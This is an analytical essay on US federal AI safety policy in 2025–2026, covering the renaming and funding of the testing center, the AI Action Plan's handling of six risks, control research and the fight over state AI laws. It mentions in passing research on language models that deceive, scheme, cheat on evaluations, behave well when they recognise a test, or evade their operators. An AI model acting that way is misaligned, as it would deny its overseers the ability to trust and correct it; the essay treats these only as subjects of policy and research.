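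In early May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before and after release. Goldman reported that CAISI said it had completed more than 40 such evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The deals came about four weeks before Trump signed his June 2026 order on voluntary testing.

Mythos was only about a month old when CAISI gave that figure, so a small team is unlikely to have done most of the 40 evaluations in response to it. CAISI gave no breakdown by date, so the total may include tests from the Biden years, and a count does not show how thorough each test was. Still, together with the work on ChatGPT Agent and DeepSeek, the figure makes it very unlikely that testing stopped completely in 2025. Preservation therefore seems to explain why a testing team existed in 2026. The three new agreements, however, came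 while the White House was reconsidering its policy because of Mythos, so relearning may explain why more companies were then working with that team.

CAISI was much more open about Chinese models than American ones. In late 2026, its main page still featured an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released that June. AISI had published long reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but most of the 40 evaluations are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether staff continued to test American models for autonomy after the word disappeared from their task list. The page also featured a research post on cheating in evaluations of AI agents, a mild form of unintended model behavior, so the center had not dropped that subject from its research.

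### The consortium

The consortium kept "Safety" in its name for almost a year after the word was removed from the institute's name. NIST announced a new name on 29 May 2026 and said the group would now focus on "AI innovation and adoption", with six task groups on different aspects of measurement and evaluation. According to The National (2026), NIST said the change would help carry out Trump's Action Plan.

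The consortium kept the word "safety" in its name longer than CAISI did, but produced little in that time that anyone outside could see. FedScoop called the announcement the first news of the consortium in some time and wrote that its activities since 2024 had been unclear. NIST put its membership at about 280, the same figure the Department of Commerce had given in its account of the Biden order's first year. CAISI, by contrast, continued testing after "safety" was dropped from its name.

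### Money and directors

The institute's budget hardly changed between administrations. Goldman reports that a 2024 spending bill included up to $10 million to establish AISI, and that in January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand CAISI, along with $55 million for NIST's other AI research and measurement. In November 2026, the Associated Press put the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)).

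Flat funding fits the preservation reading, but funding this small also fits the shallow one. If officials in both parties thought advanced AI might help someone kill large numbers of people, $10 million was very little to spend on finding out. Congress shares the responsibility, since it sets the budget. OpenAI and the America First Policy Institute, among others, have called for more money. The latter, a conservative think tank close to Trump's movement, said CAISI was underfunded compared with similar bodies abroad. Its support is some evidence that testing had not become a purely Democratic cause.

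The center had less continuity at the top:

- **Elizabeth Kelly** led AISI from early 2024 until shortly after Trump's inauguration, and later joined Anthropic.
- **Collin Burns**, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI in April 2026 and lost the job within days. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of his appointment.
- **Chris Fall**, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced Burns at the end of April. He resigned in July after about three months without a public explanation, as Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported.

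The head of NIST has been acting director since then. Burns was dismissed during an open conflict between the administration and Anthropic, and that conflict may have counted against him more than his views on AI risk. The turnover suggests that the White House and the Commerce Department had not agreed on who should run the center, just as they were giving it a larger role. Technical staff seem to have kept the work going while senior officials paid little attention, until Mythos made the center important. An administration that had carefully preserved Biden's testing program under another name would probably have handled the turnover better.

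### Britain's change from "Safety" to "Security"

Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit and almost four months before Lutnick's announcement. It became the AI Security Institute and kept its initials. Fortune reported that the government said the institute would no longer focus on social problems such as bias and the spread of disinformation by AI.

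A change of governing party does not explain the timing. A Conservative government founded the institute in 2023, and Labour kept the name for seven months after taking power in July 2024. Labour is also a center-left party with no general objection to work on discrimination, so it had little reason to treat such work as its opponents' program.

Both institutes nevertheless dropped bias and disinformation but kept cyberattacks and weapons, which weakens a purely partisan account of the American change. There may be a practical reason. A small team of machine learning experts with access to unreleased models can contribute something on weapons and hacking that other agencies can't, whereas existing regulators already deal with discrimination. Governments also find it easier to justify secret testing and secret results when the subject is national security.

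The British case isn't independent evidence, though. Ministers wanted good relations with Trump and may have chosen the word "security" partly to please Washington, although the prime minister's office had denied following Washington's lead on the Paris statement. If so, American party politics indirectly helped change the British name. The comparison does show that a government can drop the word "safety" and still spend heavily on the work, since the British institute had about eight times CAISI's budget in 2026.

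### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) gives its number as Executive Order 14434. The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not existing rules, contracts or grants, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump had tried out the name at the United Nations the week before. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

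Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, and many warnings about loss of control concern systems of that kind. Trump's order instead defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, as *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) points out. The legal definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, so an agency's spam filter counts as Super Intelligence. Trump gave Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress.

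The Commerce Department renamed CAISI to match. The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the June 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The other changes are small, such as "NIST staff" where the earlier version named a particular NIST laboratory. It still uses the name "Department of Defense", though Trump had ordered agencies to replace it with "Department of War" a year earlier.

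The change to "Super Intelligence" was almost purely a change of name, because the president fixed the new term's legal meaning in the same document. Trump's stated reason was that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. His change shows a problem with many readings of the 2025 renaming. If the loss of "safety" meant that officials no longer feared AI, then by the same reasoning "Super Intelligence" would mean that they now believe machines have surpassed humanity.

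Renaming an agency takes little effort, so a new name shows more about how officials want to be seen than about what they believe or will do. In June 2025 they wanted developers and Republican voters to associate the center with innovation, and in 2026 they wanted to present AI as an American triumph. A new name is more informative when tasks, money or staff change with it. The removal of content authentication in March 2025 is better evidence of the administration's priorities than either new name, although it attracted less attention.

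Names can still have practical effects. A researcher who wants to work on AI safety may not apply to a center for innovation, and a foreign institute may be less willing to share results with a body whose tasks include fighting foreign regulation. The 2026 order mostly caused confusion. Giella found both "SI" and "AI" on the same pages of several departments' websites. Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would too. Trump gave a mild warning in December, saying that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

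### Closer to the White House

The changes in who controlled the center during 2026 may matter more than its latest name. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In April, the month Burns arrived and left, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

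On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously. It also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on the safety of AI systems were no longer public. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center.

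Critics feared that political staff could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since Kratsios, who in 2025 had listed existential risk among ideological fixations, would be well placed to stop research on loss of control. But he would also be among the first to hear if testers found a model that evaded its operators, and he could take the result straight to the president.

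The center never had the legal independence of the Federal Reserve, and Biden's White House had also given it instructions. Publication was its main protection against political interference, because outside researchers could check its methods and notice when a conclusion didn't follow from the data. Since the center stopped publishing its reports, Congress and the public have had no good way to find out whether anyone has changed them.

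## The July 2025 AI Action Plan

Seven weeks after the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the institute's name, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January. The plan proposed a long list of work for the renamed center. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed its introduction, Rubio as national security adviser.

The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Under each topic, the drafters explain a problem in a paragraph or two and then list "Recommended Policy Actions", usually with the agencies that should carry them out. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, counts 103 of these recommendations. They have less legal force than an executive order. The plan places no legal obligations on companies, and most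 of the recommendations need a further order, regulation or budget before they change anything.

The AI Action Plan describes AI as a race that the United States must win, and it calls Biden's revoked policies "dangerous actions". But the last of the three principles that apply to the whole plan is that the country must stop others from misusing or stealing its technology and must "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". In Paris, Vance had spoken only of theft and hostile use. Unforeseen risks could include nearly anything in the Biden order.

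### The six risks compared

| Risk | What the Biden order required | What the Action Plan recommends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reports and guidance on AI in courts, policing, benefits, hiring and housing | Removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the federal risk framework; buying only models free of "ideological bias" | Dropped |
| Disinformation | Guidance on labeling AI-generated content | Removing references to misinformation; protecting courts from faked evidence; testing Chinese models for propaganda | Narrowed |
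| Jobs | Reports on the labor market; best practices for employers | Continuous study of job losses and wages; a research hub; retraining | Kept |
| Cyberattack | Reports from developers on tests for software vulnerabilities | Voluntary testing; a center for sharing information on threats; guidance for companies | Kept, without compulsory reports |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Reports from developers on tests for biological weapons; screening of synthetic DNA orders | Voluntary testing; DNA screening with enforcement | Kept, without compulsory reports; DNA screening strengthened on paper |
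| Loss of control | Reports from developers on tests for self-replication | Research on interpretability, control and robustness | Reworded and narrowed |

The plan covers much of the same subject matter as the Biden order but leaves out the order's strongest instrument, a legal duty on private companies to report on cyberattacks, weapons and self-replication. It recommends that the government test frontier models "in partnership with" the companies that make them, but it doesn't call for those companies to report anything on the three subjects.

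The jobs row is the most surprising, given what Vance had said in Paris. The Action Plan's introduction repeats his position that AI will complement Americans' work and not replace it. A few pages later, the plan recommends paying to retrain people after "AI-related job displacement". It also recommends that the government's statistical agencies study displacement and wages, and that a new hub at the Labor Department plan for a range of possible effects. These measures would make little sense if officials were certain that AI would replace nobody. Biden had asked for a report and some best practices, so on this risk the Action Plan is at least as ambitious as the earlier document.

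On disinformation, the AI Action Plan accepts that deepfakes (convincing fake audio, video or photographs) are a risk "apparent to many Americans", but its remedies cover a small part of the problem. It suggests that the Justice Department encourage agencies that hold hearings to adopt a standard for suspected deepfakes, and that NIST turn one of its research programs into a guideline and a benchmark for forensic experts. It also mentions a law Trump had already signed against sexually explicit deepfakes. It proposes nothing for marking AI-generated content at its source, which had been one of AISI's original tasks.

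### "Safety", "alignment" and "control"

The word "safety" occurs once in the plan's main text, in "safety-critical", which describes uses of AI where a failure could hurt people. "Loss of control", "existential" and "catastrophic" don't occur. AI researchers generally use "alignment" for the match between a system's goals and those of the people it serves, but the plan uses it in asking CAISI to check Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points". The plan's usual terms of praise for an AI system are "secure", "reliable", "robust" and "resilient".

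Searching the AI Action Plan for the word "safety" can't settle much about whether it supports safety work, since Britain dropped the word from its AI institute's name and continued the work. A half-page section titled "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" is a better test. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. Robustness is a model's ability to keep working properly when someone tries to trick it. The AI Action Plan doesn't define control.

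They begin with an admission that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood". Engineers know in general how a language model works but often can't explain why it gave a particular answer. That makes its behavior hard to predict, and an unpredictable system is hard to use in defense or anywhere else that lives depend on it. The drafters conclude that research breakthroughs would let the United States use AI more fully in national security. They recommend three things:

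- a research program led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF)
- priority for the same subjects in the government's next research strategy
- a hackathon in which outside experts test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws

In this passage, "control" mainly means reliability in defense use. The drafters say the armed forces can't depend on AI and promise that fixing this problem would let the forces use more of it. Breaking Defense, a news site on military technology, read the passage the same way and connected it to language models' habit of producing falsehoods.

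Later official documents give "control" a broader meaning. In January 2026, the Republican-led House Science Committee explained AI control as "ensuring AI systems remain in human control" in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), its briefing for a hearing with Kratsios. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), released in June, is the research agenda for the program that the July 2025 plan had recommended. It defines control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which still sounds like reliability. But it also says that keeping increasingly autonomous systems controllable is becoming a critical challenge, that current methods do not scale well, and that the research should prepare for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems".

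That last aim is very close to preventing loss of control. DARPA's agenda draws on conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan, so it is some evidence that they had the broader meaning in mind in 2025. It is weaker evidence than it would have been a year earlier, because Mythos had since appeared and might have changed what everyone involved wanted from the program. The committee's explanation is more useful on this point because it predates Mythos, so new capabilities of that kind can't account for it. However, a congressional committee can't speak for the White House.

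The two meanings lead to overlapping research. A tool that shows why a model chose a target could also show that it was deceiving its operators. But researchers who want a reliable weapon can stop once it passes tests under the conditions of its mission, while those worried about loss of control also have to consider whether the system behaved well because it recognized the test, and whether today's methods would still work on a much more capable successor.

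### Testing models for dangerous abilities

The plan deals with testing in two places, for two different purposes. The section on an "evaluations ecosystem" is mostly about whether AI works, and its proposals would have fit in Biden's order. It describes evaluations as a way to measure performance and reliability in regulated industries, and suggests that regulators explore using them to apply existing law. It also recommends guidelines to help agencies run their own tests, research on measurement, meetings at least twice a year, and places where researchers can try out systems in realistic conditions.

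The AI Action Plan covers testing models for danger in its part on diplomacy and security. It warns that leading models could soon create "novel national security risks", and lists cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and new kinds of security vulnerability. The Biden order's definition of a dangerous model had included nearly the same list, without explosives.

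The AI Action Plan gives a new reason for testing American models. It argues that because American companies are ahead, their models' current abilities are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will have soon. This argument lets an administration that dislikes regulation study the dangers of American products without accusing the companies that make them. It is also reasonable as an argument about intelligence, since a government can learn about a future threat by examining something it already has access to. But it treats adversaries as the source of the danger, so it gives no reason to test for unintended harm.

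CAISI would lead the testing with help from agencies that know about weapons and cyberattacks. It would also assess foreign systems for backdoors and hostile influence, keep its tests up to date, and try to recruit leading AI researchers. The plan left out "system autonomy", as Lutnick had in June, although the October 2024 memorandum had put it on the institute's list. It also didn't say what should happen if a test showed a model was dangerous. Biden hadn't said either, and he never gave any official the power to stop a release.

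That gap matters more because the plan promotes open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The plan calls for the United States to lead in these models and leaves the decision to release one "fundamentally up to the developer". A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded, and users can strip out the safeguards. The plan discusses the benefits of open models for small companies, researchers and American influence, but not this danger.

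### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA from specialist companies. Someone trying to build a dangerous virus could do the same, perhaps using an AI system to help design it. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Screening takes place before a design on a computer is made into a physical substance, so it protects against misuse of AI even if every safeguard in the model has failed.

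Biden's 2024 framework accepted a company's own attestation that it screened orders. The Action Plan's drafters proposed three changes:

1. Every institution with federal research funding would have to use companies that screen sequences thoroughly and verify their customers.
2. The government would create ways to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".
3. The White House science office would bring companies together to share data about suspicious customers.

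Data sharing would close a loophole that lets a buyer turned away by one company try the next. Together, these changes would be stricter than anything Biden had required on the subject. They are also the clearest case of the Trump White House judging a Biden safeguard too weak. The proposal fits the preservation reading better than any passage on AI models does.

The screening measure was politically easy for the drafters to include, since the main burden would fall on DNA companies and universities, not on AI developers. Congress had also shown some interest. The House Science Committee approved a bill in 2024, and again in 2025, that would have NIST support technical standards for screening.

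### Planning for failures

The AI Action Plan's section on incident response assumes that AI systems will sometimes fail and that the government should limit the damage to essential services. The plan calls for NIST and CAISI to work with industry so that emergency teams' standards and equipment cover AI. It calls for the federal cybersecurity agency to revise its "playbooks", the step-by-step instructions that agencies follow after a cyberattack, and to have security officers consult AI specialists. It also recommends a center where operators of power grids, hospitals and similar services could share information about threats to AI systems.

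These measures are useful whatever caused the failure. A hospital has to restore its services whether an attacker corrupted the AI system, an engineer made a mistake or the system did something nobody intended. The incident passage therefore covers loss of control more neutrally than the testing section does. However, the playbooks were written for cyberattacks, and their usual steps of isolating a machine and removing an intruder may not suit a failure caused by the AI system itself.

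### The risk framework and the order on "woke" AI

The AI Action Plan directed NIST to delete every mention of diversity programs, climate change and misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework. It gave no argument that AI systems had stopped treating people unfairly or that the framework's advice on unfair treatment was wrong. The plan also called for a review of every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had begun under Biden, to make sure none relied on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation".

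On the same day, Trump signed three executive orders to accompany the plan. One promotes exports of American AI, and another speeds up permits for data centers. The third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only large language models that meet its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to the House Science Committee, developers can meet the neutrality requirement by releasing certain information about a model, such as its evaluations.

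The order applies only to government purchases, so companies can still sell any model they like to the public. Like the Biden order that Trump had revoked, it asks developers for information about how their models behave. Biden wanted test results on weapons, hacking and self-replication, whereas Trump wanted evidence that a chatbot was politically neutral. Trump put the neutrality requirement in a signed order but left weapons testing as a recommendation.

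Biased output is a problem in AI systems, and a government may reasonably refuse to pay for a chatbot that distorts history. But the plan's drafters were partisan in choosing which biases to oppose. A system that wrongly rejects job applicants of one race is also inaccurate, yet the drafters treated documents about that kind of error as part of the problem.

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, Brandie Nonnecke accepts that more disclosure could help the public, but worries that officials could use vague language about ideology to attack legitimate ethical safeguards or exclude companies they dislike. People often disagree about whether an AI model's refusal to answer is a safeguard or an ideological distortion.

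### How analysts read the plan

People who worked on AI risk mostly welcomed the plan. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, put the section on national security risks first and said that giving the government the staff and authority to guard against them should be "a bipartisan priority". He also praised the passages on interpretability, control and incident response. Bullock had supported Commerce's compulsory reporting rule a year earlier, so a general dislike of regulation doesn't explain his approval.

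Nonnecke saw an emerging bipartisan consensus in many of the provisions. She went too far in comparing the plan's evaluations to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. A drug company can't sell a new medicine without that approval, but the plan would not have stopped a developer from releasing a model that failed every test.

On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* calls the plan "a breath of fresh air" compared with the Biden order. It also says the administration takes AI's risks seriously, especially those to national security, without letting them dominate. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, another conservative think tank, is more critical. It cites research that found deception and scheming in language models and stresses that this work came "not from AI doomers". It calls the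 plan's recommendations on interpretability "modest given the potential risks" and argues for a dedicated national effort. It also finds that roughly a third of the recommended actions have no lead agency, and that the plan has no timelines or clear commitment of new money.

The AEI article does not fit the partisan reading well. Its writer supported the plan's aims and belonged to Republican intellectual circles, yet wanted the government to do more about unpredictable and deceptive models. By July 2025, then, some conservatives were already treating such models as a technical problem. Two months later, Kratsios described existential risk as an ideological fixation, even though he had signed a plan that recommended research on control.

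Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that studies the security implications of advanced AI, gave the most detailed response. They noted that the plan mentions CAISI 17 times, weeks after the center's survival had been in doubt. But Jenny Marron pointed out that all three companion orders were about promoting American AI, and she asked whether the security recommendations would get orders too. Oscar Delaney thought the plan should have called for more transparency from American developers, since the models they use internally may be more advanced than anything a rival has.

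Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien raised the most important objection. They agreed that the United States had good security reasons to want to lead, but said the plan's focus on a race downplayed a danger that China would share: "powerful AI systems operating outside of any human's control". They suggested that the two countries might agree to keep features that make current systems easier to control, such as reasoning in ordinary language that people can read.

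The Bletchley declaration had described unintended loss of control as a problem for every country. The plan instead presents a better understanding of AI as an American advantage, which Guest and O'Brien identify as its main difference from the older risk language. A government that sees control research this way has reason to fund it but also to keep the results from rivals, even though rivals' uncontrolled systems could hurt Americans too.

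### What agencies had carried out by late 2026

According to the Wilson Center, by 27 August 2026 the administration had completed seven of the 103 recommendations, partly carried out 54 and begun work on nine. The auditors could not verify anything about the other 33 from public evidence. They counted a recommendation as completed if an agency had produced a public document or program, which is a modest standard. They found much less evidence of trained workers, finished buildings or other results. Some security work is secret, so an audit of public sources may miss part of it.

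Among the recommendations that matter most for the six risks, progress was uneven.

| Recommendation | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Research on interpretability, control and robustness | Program launched in June; no active projects listed in August |
| Testing for national security risks | CAISI testing models and publishing some results as of August |
| DNA screening with enforcement | No new government-wide rule found by August |
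| Data sharing among DNA companies | No mechanism found by August |
| AI incident response | White House group ordered work on incident reporting in October |
| Removals from the risk framework | Revision still in progress in August |
| Retraining for workers | About $50 million in grants announced |

The research program is called AI Forge. DARPA and its partners held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. In June they published a list of 15 research problems, as NSF announced, and asked universities to describe what they could contribute. DARPA's program page, *AI Forge*, reports nearly 130 responses. The plan was for a nonprofit to run a forum where government, companies and universities would choose and fund projects. The companies would give researchers access to powerful models and computers.

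The recommendation produced a program, but slowly. In August 2026, thirteen months after the Action Plan, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the forum's website, listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. By the autumn, according to GovSignals, the organizers had revised the agenda to include how people could keep "effective authority over agents" as AI systems' abilities grow, and the control of AI that carries out research on its own. The revised agenda was closer to the loss-of-control problem than anything in the July 2025 text, but it was still a list of questions for researchers to answer.

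Testing for national security risks was further along, mainly because CAISI already had the staff and agreements for it. The Wilson Center lists evaluations of three Chinese models, including a preliminary assessment of cyber capabilities made jointly with Britain's institute. The center found no public record of how agencies used the results when buying software or protecting infrastructure. It also says two national security memoranda carried out part of the security agenda. In one, Trump told agencies to get faster access to advanced models, plan for highly secure computing and form security partnerships with companies. The other covers cloud security and cyber governance for national security systems. Marron's question about whether the security recommendations would get orders of their own is partly settled by these memoranda.

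The proposals on DNA fared worst. The auditors found neither the new enforcement mechanisms nor the system for sharing customer data. Biden's 2024 framework still applied to federal life-sciences funding, including the attestations that the Action Plan had treated as inadequate.

In October 2026, incident response got new attention from the Super Intelligence Force, which the White House had created to carry out an accord with six leading AI developers (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). At its first meeting, the Force ordered work on ways to report AI incidents and commissioned a study of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Those three subjects correspond closely to the three examples in the Biden order's definition of a dangerous model. But by then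 officials had spent months dealing with Mythos and its successors, so the October list is better evidence that the government relearned these risks than that it preserved its earlier understanding of them.

Officials were also slow to carry out the removals. More than a year after the plan, a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) still described the revision as in progress. Delays at federal agencies, including the delay in finishing the DNA rules, are therefore poor evidence that the White House didn't want something done.

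Spending gives a better idea of priorities than the plan's text, which mentions CAISI 17 times. NSF announced a $400 million network of remotely operated laboratories, of which it would pay $380 million, and the Energy Department offered about $1.9 billion to improve the electricity grid. CAISI's allocation was $10 million a year. These sums aren't directly comparable, because power lines cost far more than software tests and the larger programs may run for several years. Even so, a small fraction of either larger sum would have been enough to multiply CAISI's budget several times.

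The achievements chosen for publicity also suggest a shift away from AI safety. GovCIO's *One Year Later*, an article in a trade publication on government technology, describes six of the most significant initiatives of the plan's first year. They concern scientific research, AI tools for civil servants, exports, health records, data center permits and a Pentagon chatbot platform with more than 1.5 million users, and none of the six is mainly about dangerous AI.

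Whitford and Dress (2026), writing for the regulatory news service MLex, thought the plan's emphasis on national security looked prescient after a year of rapid gains in AI's cyber and autonomous abilities. They added that the White House had since departed from the plan in how it handled security vulnerabilities, leaving companies uncertain about what to expect.

### How far the plan supports the preservation reading

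Cyberattacks and weapons fit the preservation reading well. The White House included both in its main AI policy document in July 2025, many months before Mythos, so the shock of that model can't explain their inclusion. CAISI then did the testing. But Biden's officials had already called these dangers national security risks, so some of this continuity didn't involve putting old worries into new words.

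The plan's treatment of discrimination fits the partisan reading much better. The drafters removed the subject by name, offered no evidence about the risk itself, and replaced it with a concern about bias that their own voters shared. The plan's treatment of job losses fits neither reading neatly. Democrats had made job losses a theme, and Vance had publicly denied the problem, yet the plan kept the topic and covered it in some detail, probably because Republicans also wanted to be the party of American workers.

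The AI Action Plan kept research on loss of control in a form that its supporters could recognize, and the officials who carried out the recommendation moved closer to the original concern over the following year. But the drafters justified the research by the military's need for dependable tools, and they proposed no way for the government to find out whether a company's model had tried to copy itself or evade its operators. University researchers could work on the problem with federal support once the program had money to give out, but officials who wanted to know about a particular model still had to rely on CAISI's voluntary agreements.

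The plan is also weak evidence of commitment. Publishing 103 recommendations takes staff time but little political sacrifice, so as a costly signal it ranks near the bottom, with the July 2023 company promises. Compulsory DNA screening with penalties would have been the main exception, because universities and manufacturers would have had to pay for it and might have resisted. A year later, the Wilson Center could find no new enforcement of that recommendation. This gives some support to a version of the shallow reading that covers both parties, in which each administration called biological weapons a grave danger and then relied on companies to confirm that they were taking precautions.

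## The Republican split over banning state AI laws

The Action Plan put no legal duties on AI companies. State legislatures could still impose them, and the White House spent much of 2025 and 2026 trying to stop that. If concern about AI risk were a Democratic position, as the partisan reading holds, Republicans in Congress and the states would have sided with the White House.

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws by passing a federal statute. Such a statute often sets a national rule to replace the state ones, but the moratorium on state AI laws that Republicans proposed in 2025 would have blocked state rules without setting a national one.

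### The moratorium in the budget bill

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most legislation needs, but requires provisions to affect federal spending or revenue. On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, released a version that tied the ten-year ban to $500 million in new broadband grants, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Pluribus News, a site that covers state policy, reported that the drafters now called the ban a "temporary pause".

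The opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Cruz tried to save the ban by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who thought it would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy. They agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws, but Blackburn abandoned the deal within days. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, sponsored an amendment to remove the ban, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on 1 July.

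Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the ban on state AI laws. He told The Dispatch, a conservative magazine, that different rules in every state would be a huge mistake, since China wasn't regulating AI province by province. The vote was also a defeat for Kratsios and Sacks, who had backed the measure, and for Microsoft and Meta, which had made it a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

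The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed the idea. Tillis cast the only vote against removing the moratorium, so Cruz must have voted to remove his own proposal, and he said that week that it would "absolutely" come back. Once the deal with Blackburn had collapsed, senators who liked the moratorium had little to gain by voting for it. House Republicans had passed a version weeks before. The 17 governors are better evidence of a split, because they objected to this part of a Republican president's bill before anyone knew the Senate would remove it.

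### What the opponents objected to

Few of the reasons Republicans gave in 2025 for opposing the moratorium concerned catastrophe. According to The Markup (2025), Republican dissenters in the Senate argued that it would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights. Axios (2025) reported that some thought their own states had valuable AI rules and disliked the threat to popular internet grants. Tennessee, for example, had passed a law in 2024 to stop AI from copying singers' voices and likenesses. Cantwell gave similar reasons, mentioning robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

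Someone can hold any of these objections while dismissing talk of AI-designed weapons or loss of control. A believer in states' rights, for example, might object equally to a federal ban on state fishing laws. So the vote shows that many Republicans wanted some AI regulation, but not that they shared the Biden administration's gravest fears. Republican legislators raised those fears more directly in 2026.

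| Objection to federal preemption | Republicans who raised it | What it implies about catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Children's safety and privacy | Blackburn | Nothing |
| Deepfakes and jobs | Dissenting senators | Little |
| States' right to make their own laws | State legislators and some members of the House | Nothing |
| Loss of broadband grants | Dissenting senators | Nothing |
| Dangers from frontier models | More than 50 state legislators, in March 2026 | Direct concern |

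### The order of 11 December 2025

Republican leaders in Congress tried to revive preemption that autumn (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025), but prominent members of their own party rejected the proposal within days (Nusca, *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation*, 2025). Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The Federal Register text of the order begins by linking American leadership in AI to national security and "dominance across many domains".

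A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump used other means. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list laws it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold broadband money and other grants from states with such laws, and he called on Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The White House said it would not target laws against fraud or laws that protect consumers and children (Levy, 2026, *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*).

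Republicans who had fought the moratorium said little at first. Beecher Local's *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump's EO punishing state AI guardrails* (2025) reported that by the next afternoon no Republican in Congress known for caution about AI had condemned Trump's order. Senators Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson and Representatives Chip Roy, Thomas Massie and Marjorie Taylor Greene had not commented. Blackburn wrote that "President Trump is right". The article appeared less than a day after the signing, so the silence is only modest evidence of deference.

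The following week, several House Republicans defended the states in interviews with NOTUS, a Washington news site. Byron Donalds of Florida opposed a blanket federal moratorium because of privacy and safety concerns, and Mike Kennedy of Utah thought states could teach Washington how to regulate AI. None of those quoted asked Trump to withdraw the order. NOTUS also obtained a memo in which the Republican strategist Chapin Fay warned party leaders against "tying ourselves to a historically unpopular tech industry". Fay was worried about losing elections, which does not imply a belief that AI is dangerous.

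In June 2026, six months after the order, Levy found no indication that the administration had carried out its threats to sue states or withhold money from them. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that in July the administration issued a proposal that singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", although Colorado had already repealed it. Discrimination is the risk on which the two parties had differed most clearly all along.

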